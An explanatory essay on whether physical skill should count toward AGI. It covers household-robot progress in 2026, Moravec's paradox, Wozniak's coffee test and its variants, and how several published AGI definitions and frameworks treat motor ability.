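# Embodied tests of general intelligence, and whether physical skill should count toward AGI

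## What an embodied test is and what it might measure

An embodied test of artificial intelligence requires the system to act through a body, real or simulated. For example, it might have to load a dishwasher rather than write an essay on how to load one. Researchers disagree about whether a machine must pass such tests to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a person, and only some definitions of AGI include physical ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term's popularity gives a false impression of agreement about what it refers to.

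By late 2026, AI's intellectual abilities had moved far ahead of its physical ones. AI systems had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But as of early December, nobody had publicly shown a robot that could go into any ordinary home and do the housework an average person does there.

### Household robots in late 2026

That last statement needs some care, because the field moves quickly. In September 2026 the American robot maker Figure published an experiment in 30 homes that it had never used for training. Gong (龚, 2026) mentions the experiment in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* ("Household robots: when will they come through the door?"), a report from a technology fair in Wuzhen, China. Thirty unfamiliar homes make a far better test than one familiar kitchen, but success in them would not show that a robot can work in any home. After the fair, Gong thought household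 robots still had a long way to go. Passing crowds had spoiled a robot dog's demonstration of finding lost objects, and another robot had lagged and stopped responding properly. Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied-intelligence centre in Shenzhen, told Gong that the main difficulty is working safely and reliably while the home changes around the robot, rather than performing any single action.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, grades robots by their level of autonomy. At level 0, a person controls every movement. A level 3 robot follows an instruction in ordinary language through several steps, and a person has to step in when it asks for help. At level 4, the robot finishes long jobs with nobody on site to intervene, and level 5 has no fixed boundaries. The AEI Team found no evidence in the literature of sustained, unattended level 4 work across a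 broad and properly validated domain.

The services on sale are consistent with this. In July 2026, Tau Robotics announced a pilot in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households, in which humanoid robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. The service costs $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, the company's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that a human operator and an AI jointly control each robot.

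MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion about the laboratories in October. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, the magazine reported that even the best robots, which can manage complicated jobs they were trained on, will probably fail when a task is new to them. The same report gives one hint to the contrary. A startup's model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although it had no training for that task.

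### The working parts, on one dishwasher

Suppose a company wants a robot to load the dishwasher in a particular kitchen. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* lists some reasons this is harder than it looks: the robot has to separate stacked plates, turn a glass over by passing it from hand to hand, and place dishes in rack slots to within about a centimetre, and no two loads are alike.

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. If it takes in camera images and a written instruction ("put the plates in the lower rack") and puts out movements, it is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Engineers usually train it on *demonstrations*, which are recorded successful performances of the task. Many demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The Robot Report described a plan to use teleoperation this way for NEO, a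 home robot from the company 1X. An owner whose NEO could not yet do a chore would book a remote operator to guide the robot through it, and the robot would learn from the session.

When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, small mistakes can lead to larger ones, which roboticists call compounding errors. If the robot sets a plate down two centimetres off, the camera image differs a little from every image in the demonstrations, so the next movement is slightly worse and the next image differs even more. One remedy, described in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, is to let the half-trained policy run, collect the situations its mistakes lead to, and have an expert supply the right action for each.

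Engineers can also train or test the policy in *simulation*, a software model of the kitchen where mistakes do no physical damage. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a benchmark of household tasks, runs this way. Good results in a simulator do not establish that a physical robot will manage the same tasks, and Gong notes that simulated data is a particularly poor substitute for real data when tasks involve soft objects and complicated contact.

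Finally, a *held-out task* is a test task, or a version of one, that the developers kept out of training. A held-out version of the dishwasher task might involve a mug of a new shape, or a different make of dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen. The result in the stranger's kitchen would be much more informative, but both tests count as held-out, so a reader can't judge from the label alone how much a test differed from the training.

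### Skill, range and speed of learning

A score on an embodied test can measure at least three different things. *Physical skill* is the share of attempts at one task that succeed today, however much practice or data the system has had for it. *Range* is the share of tasks on a list at which the system reaches a pass mark, say 80 percent success. *Speed of learning* is measured by the fewest hours of practice or data the system needs to reach the pass mark on a task for which nobody had prepared it. *Physical adaptation* is how quickly and how widely a system becomes competent at such tasks.

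Suppose a robot's makers record 10,000 demonstrations at one dishwasher, train a policy on them and then freeze it. The robot loads that dishwasher correctly 99 times in 100. At a machine with a different rack, it jams a plate against the wire, and it still does so on the thousandth try because a frozen policy doesn't change with practice. Its skill on the first machine is close to perfect, but its speed of learning is zero, so no value of h will get it to the pass mark on the second. A houseguest is the reverse case, since she puts the bowls in the wrong place on the first evening but gets it right on the second.

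A wide range of skills can mislead in the same way. A company could repeat the exercise for 500 chores and sell a robot that still could not learn the 501st. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list the ability to perform many set tasks and the ability to be trained for any task as separate notions of generality. They add that most papers that rely on the term never define it. Liu, in Gong's report, thinks robot companies will compete mainly on how quickly their robots adapt rather than on how many skills they have, because nobody can train a separate system for every household.

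Real demonstrations are often hard to place on this scheme. In January 2026, Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes four minutes of work with no resets or human intervention. The task took 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that nobody could tell how the robot would cope with another kitchen layout. The video is therefore evidence of skill at one task on at least one occasion. Newman (2026) argues more generally in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demo video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do.

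Figure's earlier dishwasher post is relevant to learning. The company reported that the model that had folded towels and sorted packages took up the new chore with "just new data" and no new algorithms, but it did not report how much data. It is also unclear who did the learning, since people had to collect the data and retrain the model before the robot could improve.

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of chores that he thought would be hard for the robots of the day, including using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the startup Physical Intelligence, describes an attempt at the list with a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the company had already trained on many other tasks. For most chores, the team collected under nine hours of new data. The resulting policies succeeded 52 percent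 of the time on average. The team then gave the same further training to a model that could interpret images and text but had no robot experience. It completed none of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way through them on average.

That comparison shows why learning speeds are hard to compare. *Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level, and it depends heavily on *prior experience*, everything the learner brings to the task. Nine hours was enough for a model already trained on a large stock of robot data, but not for one without that training. The houseguest who masters an unfamiliar dishwasher in an evening draws on a childhood of handling dishes, and on an evolutionary history before that.

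### Moravec's observation

AI can prove theorems but still has trouble with chores such as loading a dishwasher. The usual explanation goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, still judged that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity.

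Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for roughly a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. People therefore see and move superbly without noticing, and find abstract thought hard because they are bad at it. Physical Intelligence offers a more mundane explanation, which is a lack of data. Language models learn from what people write, and nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a pan, partly because everyone knows how and partly because no one could put it into words. On this account, the paradox comes mostly from a shortage of recordings of physical tasks, and will fade as companies make them.

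In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) doubts that there is a paradox to explain. He objects that no one has tested it against a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but researchers find neither group interesting. If they ignore both groups, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty, whether or not that relation holds for tasks in general. He also thinks the idea predicts badly. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012, and people quietly stopped citing it.

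A weaker version of Moravec's paradox survives this criticism. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that how hard a task is for people correlates weakly at best with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. If the correlation is this weak, we cannot infer from a robot's failure to load a dishwasher that the task takes more intelligence than proving theorems, or from an AI's proof of a theorem that loading a dishwasher will be easy.

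### What happens when people train for the test

Any of these measurements can become unreliable once developers start working towards it. Under Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A score is informative at first because having the underlying ability is the most likely way to get a high one. When people are under pressure to raise the score, they look for easier ways.

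Suppose a benchmark uses one model of dishwasher and a set of twenty dishes. A laboratory buys the same dishwasher and dishes, records demonstrations for a month, and raises its robot's score from 40 to 95 percent. The laboratory has not cheated, and the robot is better at that task. But it may be hardly any better with other dishwashers, and a reader who took the score as a measure of household ability would be badly wrong. The benchmark has become a *narrow target*, which means that developers train for it so specifically that a high score is no longer evidence of general ability.

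Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the same problem across AI research. Test material leaks into training data and models overfit to the benchmark, so scores are a poor guide to real use, but people keep chasing top scores because they bring money and reputation. They are sceptical even about ARC, a set of abstract puzzles intended to reward handling new problems over practice, because publicity makes it another score to chase.

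Holson's chores are a milder case. Physical Intelligence had not picked the tasks and the work was not a focused research project, so its results are some evidence of how easily a well-prepared model learns an announced chore. They are much weaker evidence about an unannounced one, because the team collected data for each item on the list. Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see almost all of the list done in the first three months. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he now sets harder tasks, asking for a robot that can help a person carry a coffee table through a door and one that can get into a car and buckle its own seat belt.

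### Three claims about the body

People who say general intelligence must involve a body may mean quite different things, and an argument for one claim can look like an argument for another.

The *development claim* is the causal claim that a system needs a body to become intelligent. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robust competence comes from tying perception closely to action, without an elaborate internal model of the world. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* continues that tradition by treating intelligent behaviour as emerging from the interaction of agent, body and surroundings. An embodied test does little to settle the claim, because a system's performance does not show whether it needed a body to become intelligent. A bodiless system that was clearly generally intelligent would refute the claim. Theorem-proving models that learned largely from text look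 like a step in that direction, though a defender can reply that people with bodies wrote the text.

The *definition claim* is that physical ability is part of intelligence. No experiment can decide this, since it concerns how to use a word, but anyone who makes the claim has to distinguish intelligence from hardware. One of Holson's hardest tasks was to turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up. Physical Intelligence did not attempt it, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. A slimmer gripper would not make the robot more intelligent, so the claim is more plausible if it concerns the control of a body rather than its strength or shape.

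The *evidence claim* is that physical tasks are a good way to find out whether a system is intelligent, whether or not physical ability is part of intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal to have a machine make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is easiest to read this way. Someone who believes that intelligence consists only of thinking can still accept such a test, on the grounds that working in an unfamiliar kitchen takes a lot of thinking that is difficult to rehearse.

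Unlike the definition claim, the evidence claim can turn out false for a particular task, and people have misjudged it before. Researchers once listed computer vision among the "AI-complete" problems, which they expected only a generally intelligent machine to solve, but machines learned to recognise objects without being generally intelligent. Holson made a similar but smaller mistake when he chose chores that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. He then visited Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots had no force sensing. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

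## Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

The coffee test began as a prediction Steve Wozniak made in 2007, when the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now asked him whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. He answered that it was coming very slowly. He expected each robot to master a single job, but said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes his reasons. He said making coffee draws on "10, 20 years of your lifetime", in which a person learns to walk through a house, open a door properly, turn back after going the wrong way, find the kitchen and spot what might be a coffee machine. He thought a computer would have to go through the same learning. He said that nobody could program these things, and that the way to learn them was to watch other people make coffee.

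The blogger thought Wozniak had confused learning with problem-solving. Most of the years a person spends learning to make coffee go to basic motor skills, and someone who has those skills can find the kitchen in a friend's house within seconds. A robot also doesn't have to learn the skill the way a person does. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without learning the game, because its programmers had done the learning and built the results into the machine. The blogger expected that engineers would eventually build machines that could do anything a dog can do, without solving the problem of genuine intelligence.

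Wozniak was closer on the method. Robots that handle kitchen objects today mostly learn from demonstrations rather than following movements that engineers wrote by hand. But the point about Deep Blue still applies, because a company that trains a policy on thousands of recordings of people making coffee has prepared it for the task much as IBM's programmers prepared Deep Blue.

### How the doubt became a test

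The version most people now cite dates from 2010. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace it to the magazine Fast Company, which asked whether a computer could go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak himself also dared inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup, and suggested it as a goal for some 15-year-old. His own house would be easier than an average one, because a team could find out which coffee machine he owns and practise on it.

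AGI researchers had taken up the remark by then. A group that met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 wanted milestones on the way to human-level AI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) listed the "Wozniak Test" as one of seven. They thought it demanding enough to be an embodied AGI's equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. They agreed with Wozniak that the task calls on many abilities at once, but not that a machine would never do it.

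Under the rules of the coffee test, the robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, come in when invited, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and will need to, but nobody may help it physically.

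### What each stage demands

The robot first has to search, deciding which door to try in an unfamiliar hallway and then which cupboard. If the householder points and says the coffee is "in that cabinet over there", the robot has to follow the gesture. Adams and colleagues add that it must avoid bumping into people, furniture or pets on the way.

Recognizing objects is harder in a kitchen than in a photograph chosen for a dataset, because a jar of instant coffee may stand half hidden beside a jar of cocoa. Once the robot has the right jar, it may have to pour from a pot into a cup when it has never held either, which probably means watching the liquid and correcting the tilt while pouring.

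Next, the robot must work out how to use an unfamiliar coffeemaker. The rules allow a database of every model on sale, which would help but would not cover a machine with a part missing. For example, a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not. To work that out, the robot needs either some understanding of how the water moves or enough experience with other pots to guess.

Finally, the robot needs *recovery from error*, because mistakes can happen at any stage. It may have knocked at the wrong house or pressed a button that was not the power switch. In most robotics research somebody has set up the problem in advance, but here the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them", as Adams and colleagues put it.

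Recovery matters because the success rates of the other four stages multiply. A robot that completes each of those stages 90 percent of the time would make coffee in 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of homes. If it notices half of its failures and can retry once at the same odds, its success rate rises to 94.5 percent per stage and 80 percent overall, without any improvement in perception or dexterity.

Benchmarks tend to simplify the task. *RobotAgentBench* (October 2026) includes a coffee task in which the cup and the beans are already at the machine. The robot places the cup, pours the beans, puts down the bag, runs the machine and takes the cup away, then moves a pastry in and out of an air fryer. This is a reasonable test of handling objects and operating a machine, but it leaves out finding the kitchen, which was a large part of what Wozniak thought took 20 years.

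### The missing rules

Adams and colleagues were drawing up a roadmap, not setting up a contest. They postponed choosing the numbers needed to turn the coffee test into a measurement.

The coffee test has no specified number of homes. If a robot succeeds in one randomly chosen home, the usual 95 percent confidence bound rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Succeeding in all of thirty randomly chosen homes would rule out rates below about 90 percent, and ruling out rates below 95 percent would take 59 successes in a row.

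Adams and colleagues do not set a success rate for passing the test. The closest they come is an estimate that a ten-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in a variety of homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of others. They did not test any children, but the estimate is plausible, and it would put the pass mark well above 50%.

What the test measures also depends on how much practice the robot gets. If it gets a week, like the child, the test measures how quickly it learns. If its makers can first collect as many coffee demonstrations as they can afford, the test measures how well a trained skill carries over to new kitchens, which is useful to know but is much less than physical adaptation.

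The rule on help is also out of date. It bars physical assistance but does not mention a remote operator briefly taking over the arm, which is now common in home-robot services. A strict version would have to exclude this and specify whether breaking a mug or taking two hours counts as failure.

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. They reasoned that nobody could afford to program the movements for every coffeemaker in every kitchen, so the only economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn any similar chore. This was a good argument in 2012, but it depends on how much it costs to build a robot just for making coffee. A well-funded company could now pay operators to make coffee in several thousand homes and train a policy on the recordings. That policy might pass the test in a stranger's kitchen but be unable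 to boil an egg, in which case passing would show only a narrow skill, though one broader than most.

The same article offers a basis for a remedy. It warns against a "big switch statement", a bundle of specialised programs with a selector that chooses among them, and favours broad families of tasks over single ones. In the kitchen, that could mean waiting until the robot is at the door to tell it whether the householder wants coffee, porridge or the blender cleaned.

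### A job, or a whole meal

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a much broader test in 2005. His *employment test* measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He took a sample of jobs from an American employment database, including paralegal, proofreader, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, marriage and family counselor, and "maid and housekeeping cleaner". A post by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reproduces the sample and points out that the housekeeping job already includes Wozniak's test. Nilsson asked colleagues who might call the employment test far too hard what they thought human-level AI meant, since people do all of those jobs.

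Unlike the coffee test, which is pass or fail, the employment test gives a score, and this suits the uneven abilities of AI in 2026. A system with no body can score on proofreading and paralegal work but gets nothing for roofing, and at least eight of the 22 jobs in the sample are mainly manual. The test is also hard to prepare for in full. But the score counts the jobs machines can do, however they came to do them, so a thousand special-purpose machines could score as well as one general machine. Nilsson saw this and argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but the score does not measure whether machines are built that way.

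In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extended the coffee test to cooking in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk had said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. One of his five predictions was that no AI in 2029 would be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. In the version he published with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa (2022), the phrase is "any old random kitchen", and they credit Wozniak. A cook has to make many dishes, so training on a single routine would not be enough. Marcus also argued that homes are harder for AI than roads, because engineers build roads in much the same way from one town to the next, while every home is different and has its own dangers.

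Musk could win Marcus's bet even if AI never learned to cook, because AI had to manage only three of the five tasks. The other four were following a film, answering questions about a novel, writing long bug-free programs and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus later made explicit that a single system had to do all three, but cooking still did not have to be one of them.

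In December 2024, Marcus made a new bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that lists ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027. The list drops physical tasks such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the two did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. They still agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus may still have thought the kitchen was a good test, but he was willing to accept strong evidence of general intelligence without it.

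### A language model with borrowed hands

Having a person carry out an AI's instructions can help show how much of the difficulty lies in the hardware. In December 2025, someone in London tried this after reading a comment that robots still could not go into a new house and make coffee. Standing in the hallway of their own flat, they sent photographs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and followed its text instructions.

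Claude made a cup of coffee but needed a lot of help. It had trouble finding the kitchen, partly because it kept choosing among doors it had already seen instead of asking to look around. In the kitchen, it mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press. It also mistook a container of cocoa for instant coffee when a jar of instant coffee was right beside it, though it then sensibly asked for a closer photograph. It never found the kettle, which was on a counter it hadn't asked to see, so it settled for boiling water in a saucepan. Then it misjudged which burner the pan was on, and the experimenter gave up and moved the pan. Claude also forgot the milk and sugar.

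The experimenter thought Claude's most interesting fault was its habit of making do with what was already in view. A person walking down the hallway would have glanced through the kitchen door in passing, but Claude had to request each glance and requested too few.

A reader of the account estimated a rough failure rate by counting three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help. An experienced person would need perhaps seven minutes to make coffee in a strange house, so Claude made one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If mistakes occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3), which falls to a half at 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to eight minutes, so the estimate is very imprecise even if its assumptions hold.

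The experiment is useful because it takes handling out of the task. A person did the physical work, so the remaining failures were in search, recognition and keeping track of the room. But that person had common sense, sometimes guessed what Claude meant, and admitted to bending the rules in its favour. Other things counted against Claude. It saw only occasional still pictures, and nobody compared it with a person giving instructions from another room, which people are not very good at either. Another reader, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, described spending 20 minutes on a network fault because "check the cables" had not led the person on site to notice that one was missing.

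One trial of one model in one flat is also weak evidence about other models. When readers repeated the exercise, Gemini 3 Pro managed it with no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier apartment. GPT-5.5 took six minutes in a home where the kitchen was next to the entrance, and made one plausible error, failing to mention that the kettle needed opening before the tap went on. Someone else tried two later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and both failed badly. One of them told the person to press the wrong button on the espresso machine, then suggested reporting the machine to its owner as broken. The homes, machines and helpers all differed, so these results cannot be used to rank the models. They do suggest that by 2026 a language model could sometimes do the thinking part of Wozniak's task in an easy home, but they don't show whether it could do so while controlling a robot's arms.

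### Robots in homes they had not seen

By early December 2026, several robots had done parts of the test, but none had publicly passed a strict version of it. In a strict version, the robot does the whole task, starting at the front door, in dozens of homes that someone else chose, with no remote operator and with every failure reported.

Some robots have made coffee without having to find the kitchen first. In January 2024 Figure's first humanoid learned from video demonstrations to work a Keurig, which needs little more than a pod and the press of a button. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh published a system in which a robotic arm took a spoken request, made coffee and adjusted when things around it changed. This was real progress on handling objects and recovering from disruptions. But the arm did not have to enter a home, and Figure's robot was trained on a particular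 Keurig, so it did not have to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

Other robots have gone into unfamiliar homes and done chores other than making coffee. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA released in April 2025, controlled a wheeled robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. According to the company, developers had previously tested such models in settings that closely matched the training. Physical Intelligence aimed only to carry the model's existing skills into new rooms, not to demonstrate new skills or high dexterity, and the robot did not always succeed on the first try. This is good evidence about coping with a strange house, the part of the problem that Wozniak stressed, but almost none about working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

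Physical Intelligence's next releases addressed some of what was missing. In March 2026, according to its list of releases, the company added short-term and long-term memory for jobs lasting more than ten minutes. A robot searching a kitchen needs some memory of this kind to keep track of which cupboards it has already opened. The company released π0.7 in April. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports in *π0.7* that the model follows instructions in unseen environments, including jobs with several steps and various kitchen appliances, and that it operates an espresso machine "out of the box".

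That phrase means only that nobody gave the model extra training for the job before the trial. The model may still have seen plenty of espresso machines in its general training. Physical Intelligence made a stronger claim in its announcement, describing the "first signs" of a model combining pieces of different tasks to solve new ones, such as using a kitchen appliance that was new to it, or folding laundry with a robot for which there was no laundry data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* compares this to the way a language model recombines fragments of text, and reports that the company credits the training recipe more than the design of the network. The unknown-machine stage calls for this ability, if it proves reliable, but first signs are still far from success in the vast majority of homes.

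Figure's 30-home experiment comes closest in scale to a strict test. Success in every home would begin to be meaningful evidence at about that number. To pass, though, the robots would have had to complete the whole coffee task in nearly all of those homes without human intervention.

Commercial robots are furthest from meeting the condition that they work without human help. 1X planned from the start to use remote operators for NEO. A laundry company that works with Physical Intelligence folds clothes for paying customers in homes and laundromats, and it judges each new model partly by how often its remote specialists have to intervene. Fewer interventions are progress for a business, but a strict coffee test would allow none.

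## Definitions of AGI that leave physical skill out

No robot had publicly passed a strict coffee test by September 2026, when two technology executives said that AGI was here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man had named a definition or a test. GPT-6 Astra is a language model without a body, so the failures of household robots count against the two men's claims only if AGI includes physical ability, which several of the best-known definitions leave out.

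### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that an AI counts as AGI if it at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of an adult with a good education. Gary Marcus, one of its 33 co-authors, had included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen in his own list of AGI tests three years earlier.

"A Definition of AGI" divides cognition into ten components taken from a psychological theory of human abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. For each component, it adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

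| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

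In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so Hendrycks and colleagues had not officially scored any of the much stronger systems released since.

The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has no component for motor skill or touch. They explain that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of "its actuators or sensors" (actuators are motors and other parts that produce movement).

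Leaving out physical skill changes a middling score very little, but it could decide whether a top-scoring system counts as AGI. If an eleventh component for physical skill had the same weight as the existing ten and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 percent. A system with full marks on the existing ten and zero on physical skill would fall from 100 to 91 percent and would no longer count as AGI.

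### Bad hands or bad control

The reason Hendrycks and colleagues give does apply to some failures. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot failed with a dress shirt because its gripper was too wide.

If a robot with a working gripper jams a plate against the dishwasher rack, the fault is probably in its control, which is a matter of processing information. On Benjie Holson's chores, for instance, the gap between the models with and without earlier robot training came from what they had learned rather than from the robots' hands. A tester can separate control faults from hardware faults by having a person operate the same robot.

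So the stated reason justifies ignoring the quality of a robot's hands, but not ignoring how well the system uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply it inconsistently. A tenth of their score is for speed, including simple reaction time and the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Reaction time depends partly on chips and network connections, and moving a pointer is a simple form of motor control.

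Brain injuries provide a better argument for leaving out motor skill. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, can make someone's hands very clumsy even though their muscles are strong and healthy. Most people would not conclude from the clumsiness that the person had become less intelligent. If they are right, fine motor control isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, even though the brain does it.

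But this argument does not cover every part of a physical task. The woman with clumsy hands could still look at an unfamiliar coffeemaker, work out that the lid has to come off first, and tell a friend to lift it. Most people would call that thinking, and a definition limited to the mind should include it.

*A Definition of AGI* includes a little reasoning about physical objects and space. In one picture puzzle, the system has to choose the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. In another question, it has to say whether the refrigerator is on its left or right when the system faces the kitchen window. The zipper puzzle belongs to visual reasoning, which also includes mental rotation and reading charts and is worth 2 percent of the total. GPT-5 scored zero in that category. None of the listed abilities involves handling an unfamiliar object and improving with practice.

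### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* compares nine earlier definitions, then proposes a grid that rates systems by performance and by breadth, from narrow to general. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent.

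"Levels of AGI" limits its general column to "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. It gives several reasons, including that most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks. This is true of the definitions it reviews, but it only describes how people use the word. The paper adds that physical abilities seem to lag behind other AI abilities. That is a strange reason to leave them out, since long-term memory lagged too, and Hendrycks and colleagues treated that as one of their main findings.

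Morris and colleagues are more convincing on whether AGI needs a body to develop. They accept that a system may need one to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. If so, a body would be critical to some paths to AGI, but physical ability still wouldn't have to be part of the definition.

"Levels of AGI" also says that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. Its grid does not reflect the first point. Only non-physical tasks count towards the general column, so a language model that learned to cook would stay in the same place on the grid.

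Morris and colleagues suggest that a critic can show a system is *not* AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be an obvious choice, but it doesn't count because the tasks must be non-physical.

DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes some physical skill. Three of the 2023 authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, also worked on it. It lists ten mental faculties. One of them, "generation", or producing outputs, includes motor control, meaning the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, alongside speech, text and computer use.

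Burnell and colleagues separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. When a robot loads a dishwasher, keeping a plate level while lowering it is generation, but deciding to pull out the lower rack before picking up the plates is planning, which belongs to another faculty. The distinction is useful for diagnosing failures, and it avoids treating everything a robot does as a hardware question.

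They leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of this first version. They say these senses could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing, but their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. They also leave processing speed off the list of faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a tenth of their score.

Under the framework, testers would give the same held-out tasks for each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence.

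Such a profile would not necessarily reveal an inability to move. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results within a faculty, and the simplest method they mention is to aggregate them. A system with superb prose and speech could then beat the median person at generation without being able to lift a cup. Nobody can test this in practice, because the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems.

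### A test for remote workers

AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The test covers only work done through a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of this work for either an AI or a skilled professional. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it goes. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

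The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance. Ng objects to fixed benchmarks because AI teams end up tuning their models to the published questions, if only indirectly. It is much harder to tune a model for a job the judge hasn't invented yet. Since the test period can include training, the test can also measure how fast a system learns, which a coffee test with unlimited preparation does not. But Ng does not say how many judges or jobs the test would need, and an AI that learned to answer calls in a week would have shown only that it could learn one job.

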